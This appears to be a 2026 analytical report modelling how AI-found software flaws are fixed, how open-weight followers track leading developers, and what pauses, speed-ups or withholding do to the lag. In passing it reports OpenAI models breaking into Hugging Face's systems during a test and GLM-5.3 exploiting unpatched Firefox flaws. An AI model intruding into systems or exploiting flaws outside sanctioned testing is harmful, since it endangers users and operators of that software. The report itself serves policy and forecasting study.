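When repairs are slow, fixing dangerous flaws first can preserve the benefit of defenders' head start. Suppose one flaw in ten is dangerous, defenders find 20% a month and maintainers can fix 200 a month. If maintainers take reports in random order, they will fix about 100 dangerous flaws in five months. If they can recognise the dangerous ones and fix them first, they will fix about 690, nearly two-thirds of the dangerous flaws in the software.

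### Do repairs use up the stock?

The model assumes that software flaws run out, but security researchers have long disagreed about whether they do. Eric Rescorla concluded in 2005 that the available data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery in a piece of software over long periods. If flaws are plentiful enough to keep the rate constant, fixing one hardly lowers an attacker's chance of finding another.

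In a 2006 study, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter followed 15 versions of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, over seven and a half years. Flaws that were in the code from the start made up 62% of all those reported, and the rate at which people reported them fell significantly. But the decline was slow, and these flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. If defenders find a constant share of the remaining flaws each month, that share is at most 2.2%.

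The two results conflict less than they appear to. At 1% a month, discoveries in unchanged software fall by only 11% a year, a decline that noisy data could easily hide. Where programmers keep adding code, discoveries can stay level even though each repair permanently removes a flaw, as they did in the example before the new model arrived.

Better tools for finding flaws should make repairs more valuable. An attacker who finds 1% of flaws a month has an 11% chance of finding a particular flaw within a year, so fixing it is usually wasted effort. At 20% a month, the chance is 93%. Rescorla's objection was strongest when searching was slow and has probably weakened since. The calculation assumes that attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws, which may not hold if they use models from different developers.

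Recent counts are consistent with a sudden rise in the search rate. Epoch AI (2026) counted the serious flaws published each month by 21 major organisations. The record before Mythos Preview was about 490, and the counts for June and July 2026 were about 1,550 and 2,500. The model predicts such a jump, followed by a decline as the stock of undiscovered flaws shrinks. Two months are too few to show a decline, and part of the jump came from more people looking. A sign of depletion would be a falling count while search effort stayed the same.

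### The queue in Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic publishes running counts of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. Two snapshots about two months apart give a rate for each stage. The earlier column combines a count from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) with the number reviewed by 26 August from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

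| | Around 1 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 | +11,813 |
| Candidates reviewed by outside experts | 5,008 | 6,376 | +1,368 |
| Reported to maintainers | 2,096 | 5,087 | +2,991 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 | +1,652 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 | +174 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 | +15 |

Candidate vulnerabilities pile up waiting for review, well before the repair stage. Anthropic wrote in October that it was short of people to check what its models found, and by November outside experts had reviewed only 17% of the candidates. As with Huawei's chips, the scarcest input limits output, so finding more candidates does not increase it.

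Anthropic responded with OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects that sign up. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from a security company critical of the programme, objects that this leaves maintainers to check the findings. It reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Outside reviewers had confirmed 94% of the candidates they examined, so either the scanner's reports were worse or maintainers use a stricter definition of a security flaw.

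At 15 repairs in two months, maintainers would need more than 50 years to fix the 5,087 reported flaws. This constant-rate forecast deserves little trust, because Anthropic's ledger is a poor record of repairs. Garrity notes that it was not updated between 22 May and early September. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, relayed VulnCheck's finding that the project had led to only 217 fixes. But Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

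Large companies probably used the head start better than volunteers did. Companies usually publish a flaw when they have a fix ready, so the fivefold rise in Epoch's monthly count suggests their repairs rose too. In open-source software, reported flaws accumulated much faster than recorded repairs, so open-source software is near the top of the table in the worked example.

VulnCheck counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had so far exploited only two. Defenders may have fixed the others in time, or attackers may have had easier targets. Some attacks also go unnoticed.

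A fix protects users only after they install it. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in Firefox after developers had published the fixes but before users had received them. In the model, m should therefore count only fixes that have reached users, which makes it smaller than the number of fixes written.

Anthropic widened access to its security models in October and merged its programmes into three tiers. Experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* welcomed the faster discovery but called repair the real bottleneck. Wider access raises f, but open-source projects mostly need a higher m.

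### Whether open weights help defenders too

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to restricted access. According to Baptista and Chen, the company argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not just to a few closed-model companies. Another advantage, according to AISI, is that organisations can run open-weight models privately without sending any data to the developer.

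Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test in July. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes the systems that stopped this attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

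Both arguments fit the model, but they apply to different defenders. A small project may have 50 hidden flaws and a maintainer with time to fix ten a month. The project is limited by how quickly it finds flaws. If it found 20% of them each month instead of 1%, about 20 would remain after five months instead of about 50. A hospital running old equipment can hardly repair anything, so better search mainly gives it a longer list of unrepaired flaws.

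Even the small project faces a race, because attackers can download the model on the same day as the maintainer. If both sides search equally well and the maintainer fixes each flaw at once, attackers will find about half of the flaws first. If the maintainer had the model five months before the attackers, two-thirds of the flaws would be gone before the race began, and attackers would find only about a sixth of the original flaws first. Anthropic's scanning service can give small projects a similar head start without releasing any weights, as long as their maintainers have time to read the reports.

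## What happens when the leader stops or speeds up

Forecasts of the open-weight lag and of the defenders' head start both assume that closed developers will keep advancing at about their present speed. As the gap equation showed, we can't tell from a steady lag whether the follower advances through its own research or through diffusion until the leader changes speed.

If the leader stops, a follower six months behind needs about twelve months to catch up when four-fifths of its speed comes from diffusion, as in the earlier example, but only six when it relies entirely on its own research. The table gives the remaining gap in months of the leader's normal progress.

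| Time since the leader stopped | Own research only | Four-fifths diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Four months | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Six months | 0 | 1.9 |

Published lags are rarely accurate to within a month, so the leader would have to stop for at least four months before an observer could tell the two apart. A restart gives the observer another chance to do so. If the leader stops for six weeks and then resumes its old speed, the gap to the follower that relies on its own research stays at 4.6. The gap to the other follower widens again to 5.7 within a year, because diffusion weakened when the gap narrowed.

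### Where the twelve months come from

No leading country has ever stopped, so any estimate of the catch-up time is a judgement. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* put the American lead over China at about 4 to 8 months and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The stated reason is that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. If the United States halted, there would be no new American models to distil.

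Methods also leak through papers and hiring, and an older post by the AI Futures Project adds that developers learn about a rival's model by talking to it. The gap equation doesn't distinguish among these leaks, though some would continue after a halt. For example, a researcher who changes jobs a month later would still bring unpublished methods along.

### Turning that judgement into a diffusion share

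Gan uses the two estimates to work out how much the follower must be copying. The catch-up time divided by the lead determines u, the initial ratio of diffusion to the follower's own progress. A catch-up time of twice the lead gives a u of about 3.9. The last column below is ln(1 + u) divided by twelve months.

| American lead | Catch-up time divided by lead | u | Diffusion's share of the follower's speed | Closing rate per month |
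|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.0 | 15.8 | 94% | 24% |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 3.9 | 80% | 13% |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58% | 7% |

This calculation assumes that the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. Gan's full model lets both sides accelerate. In it, the leader needs 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of compute, so this alone doubles research speed every year. Improving models also raise research productivity by a factor of ten over the whole period.

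The follower never deliberately slows down. Gan chose the follower's own research speed and the rate at which diffusion closes the gap so that the follower starts six months behind and catches a halted leader in twelve months. With these values, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress.

Gan describes the 81% as implied by the model, not measured. The fit has two unknowns and two targets, so it is exact and doesn't test the model. The estimate is also partly circular, because the AI Futures Project arrived at twelve months from its belief that China relies heavily on American work, and the calibration converts that belief into a percentage. The percentage is also sensitive to the catch-up time. With a six-month lead, nine months would imply 58% diffusion and 15 months would imply 89%, and "approximately a year" could mean either.

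### A check against compute

The follower's compute is a rough independent check. Gan also calculated catch-up times for followers that are all six months behind but copy less and do more of their own research. Because research speed depends on the square root of compute, each case corresponds to a share of the leader's compute.

| Diffusion's share of initial speed | Own research speed relative to the leader's | Equivalent share of the leader's compute | Time to catch a halted leader |
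|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 1.7% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 7% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 18% | 7.6 months |
| None | 0.71 | 50% | 6.0 months |
| None | 1.00 | 100% | 4.4 months |

The last follower needs less than six months because compute has grown since the leader passed through the same levels.

China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States, according to Epoch AI. Under the square-root rule, that gives it 0.38 of the research speed, which falls between the second and third rows. Diffusion would then supply about half of China's speed, and catching a halted leader would take about eight months instead of twelve. This estimate assumes that Chinese laboratories use their chips as well as American ones do, and it depends on the square root, which Gan assumed. If research speed were proportional to compute, China would have 0.14 of the speed, almost exactly that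 of Gan's calibrated follower.

How long the leader can pause also depends on how the follower spreads its compute. In the AI Futures Project's older scenario, China pools its chips in a single national effort with 10% of the world's compute, while the leading American project has 15% to 20%. A follower with half the leader's compute can keep pace without copying anything, and the leader could then pause for only six months. Pooling could therefore halve the time available for a pause without changing the measured lag.

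### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company delayed it to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, not in response to an incident. It also moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

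*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters expect a much smaller effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thought this slightly too low. The company's other research continues during the pause. Three days is about 2.5% of a four-month lag, which is too small to show up in any index.

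Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own research on better models. Amodei proposed an industry-wide rule of 60 to 90 days. The estimated delays are longer than those from the pretraining pause because the wait applies to every new model.

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
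|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Their estimates roughly agree with Lifland's, but both come from the AI Futures Project's model, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

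A partial slowdown that comes late can shrink the lead more than the size of the slowdown suggests. Gan simulated a similar rule, under which the leader's researchers must use a model that is some months old. When both countries race, the time the follower would need to catch a halted leader never falls below 9.9 months. Under the rule, it falls as low as 3.9 months, because the rule slows the leader most when the leader would otherwise be moving fastest.

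A slowdown spread over the whole period can be much deeper. Gan's leader normally devotes half of its compute to research, but it keeps its lead indefinitely with a research share as low as 0.86%. The share can be this low because the calibrated follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed. Squaring 0.13 gives about 1.7%, and half of that is about 0.86%. At a research share of 0.5%, the follower overtakes after about 20 months. If the follower copied less, the leader would need a far larger research share, so the 0.86% limit is no more certain than the 81%.

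### One company, one country or everyone

When the leading company pauses, the frontier stops advancing only until the second-best developer catches up. If that developer is a month behind, a six-week pause by the leader stops the frontier for a month at most. In October 2026 Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models were level on Epoch AI's cyber index. When two companies are level, a pause by one wouldn't stop the frontier at all, and Chinese developers could keep learning from the other.

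OpenAI had also paused its model training after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable pacing that outsiders can verify, rather than ad hoc decisions by single companies. Anthropic similarly thinks a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories all took part and could credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

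If every American company stopped and China did not, the AI Futures Project's one-year estimate would apply. The United States could resume if China came close to overtaking it. Overtaking a halted leader might not be decisive, because once Gan's follower passes the leader, it has nothing left to copy and moves at 13% of the leader's speed. In a simulation where the leader pauses for three years and then restarts, the leader still finishes first, in month 39.6.

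If both countries stopped, the gap would stay the same, and the AI Futures Project thinks an agreement to stop could provide years or even decades of extra time. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so international coordination is probably necessary. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable.

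Even if the gap stayed constant, the leader would become less safe as a pause went on. Both countries would keep adding compute, so a follower that secretly broke the agreement would catch up faster the longer the pause had lasted. In Gan's model, the time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. Diffusion also matters less as the follower's research capacity grows. Gan estimates that both countries would find an agreement worth monitoring until month 18.9, though this date depends on illustrative payoffs and monitoring costs.

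### What a four-month lag means when the leader speeds up

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. The loss, given as log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year, after that.

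A follower that repeats OpenAI's path exactly four months later would have been 0.022 × 4/12 = 0.007 behind before the change and 0.156 × 4/12 = 0.052 behind four months after it. The level gap grows sevenfold although the time lag stays the same. After that the gap stays at 0.052, because the follower has sped up too. A forecaster who extended the trend from the first four months, when the gap widened by 0.011 a month, would expect it to reach 0.14 a year after the change.

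Whether a real follower could stay four months behind depends on where its speed comes from. The table compares two followers that are four months behind when the leader's speed rises sevenfold. One does all its own research and keeps the same speed. The other is the follower from the distillation example, whose own progress is 0.2 and whose closing rate is 0.2 a month.

| Months after the speed-up | Time lag, own research only | Time lag, mostly diffusion |
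|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |
| 4 | 4.0 months | 2.9 months |
| 12 | 10.9 months | 4.5 months |
| 24 | 21.2 months | 4.8 months |

For the first four months, the follower that relies on its own research is still covering ground that the leader crossed at the old speed, so its time lag doesn't change. After that, it falls behind by almost another month every month. The other follower gains at first, because the wider gap gives it much more to copy, and its lag then settles at just under five months. Unlike a pause, a lasting speed-up makes the two followers easier to tell apart every month.

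The leader has sped up once on an index that also covers open-weight models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. By March 2026, 23 months later, an open-weight follower still moving at the leader's old speed would have been 23 − 23/1.9 = 10.9 months behind even if it had started level. Epoch measured a lag of about four months that spring, or six on its stricter rule, so open-weight developers must have sped up too. The record doesn't show whether they did so by copying the leaders' reasoning methods or through more compute and research of their own.

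### How long the new speed will last

OpenAI's loss may be a poor guide to the leader's speed. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for the break, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated progress at once. If so, the fast rate will end when the backlog runs out. The jump would still be large, because nine months at the new rate equal more than five years at the old one. A follower that relied on diffusion would close a constant percentage of the remaining gap each month, while one that relied only on its own research at the old rate would stay years behind.

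Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those scores are on Epoch's index, where the best models have gained about 14 points a year, the two models were about 19 months apart in capability. Outsiders also can't compare the loss of open-weight models with that of OpenAI's models, because the test data is private.

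Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report that METR estimates Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, the leader's advantage is self-reinforcing, because the company with the best model can use it to speed up its own research.

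But followers get the tools too, only later. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025, and that each sped up only once. On this reading, Anthropic's speed-up may have come from adopting the same change in training methods a year later, and it allowed Anthropic to catch up.

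If the leader's speed doubles and the follower's doubles D months later, a follower that started four months behind ends up (4 + D)/2 months behind. Its lag halves to two months if both speed up on the same day, stays at four if the follower speeds up four months later, and doubles to eight if it speeds up a year later.

A waiting period could shorten D. The AI Futures Project notes that companies would probably release models to the public before using them in their own research. If so, a follower could use the leader's newest model as a research tool before the leader did.

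### Models that the leader keeps to itself

A leader can also slow a follower without slowing itself down, by withholding models that the follower would otherwise train on. Diffusion through other channels, such as hiring, doesn't require access to those models. So how much withholding slows the follower depends on the share of diffusion that needs a released model.

The table shows the lags at which the gap settles after the leader starts holding every model back for three months. It uses the follower with own progress of 0.2 and a closing rate of 0.2, whose normal lag is four months. The public lag is the true lag minus the release delay.

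| Share of diffusion that needs access | True lag | Public lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 months | 1.0 month |
| Half | 5.5 months | 2.5 months |
| All | 7.0 months | 4.0 months |

In the middle row, the follower has fallen 1.5 months further behind, but outsiders see the lag shrink from 4 months to 2.5. A forecaster who extrapolated that trend would predict parity just as the leader was pulling away. In the last row, the public lag doesn't change, and outsiders can't see the withholding.

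Withholding information slows a follower only modestly in Gan's model. Permanently halving diffusion lengthens the time to catch a halted leader from 12 months to 14.9, because the follower's own research accounts for most of its progress near the end either way. Leaders also sometimes give information away deliberately. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that publishing the loss figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, as quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He thought shared safety measures mattered more.

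Theft of the leader's model could close the gap in a day, whatever the closing rate was before. The AI Futures Project considers American companies far from secure against states. It argues that slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead at the highest levels of capability than racing would.
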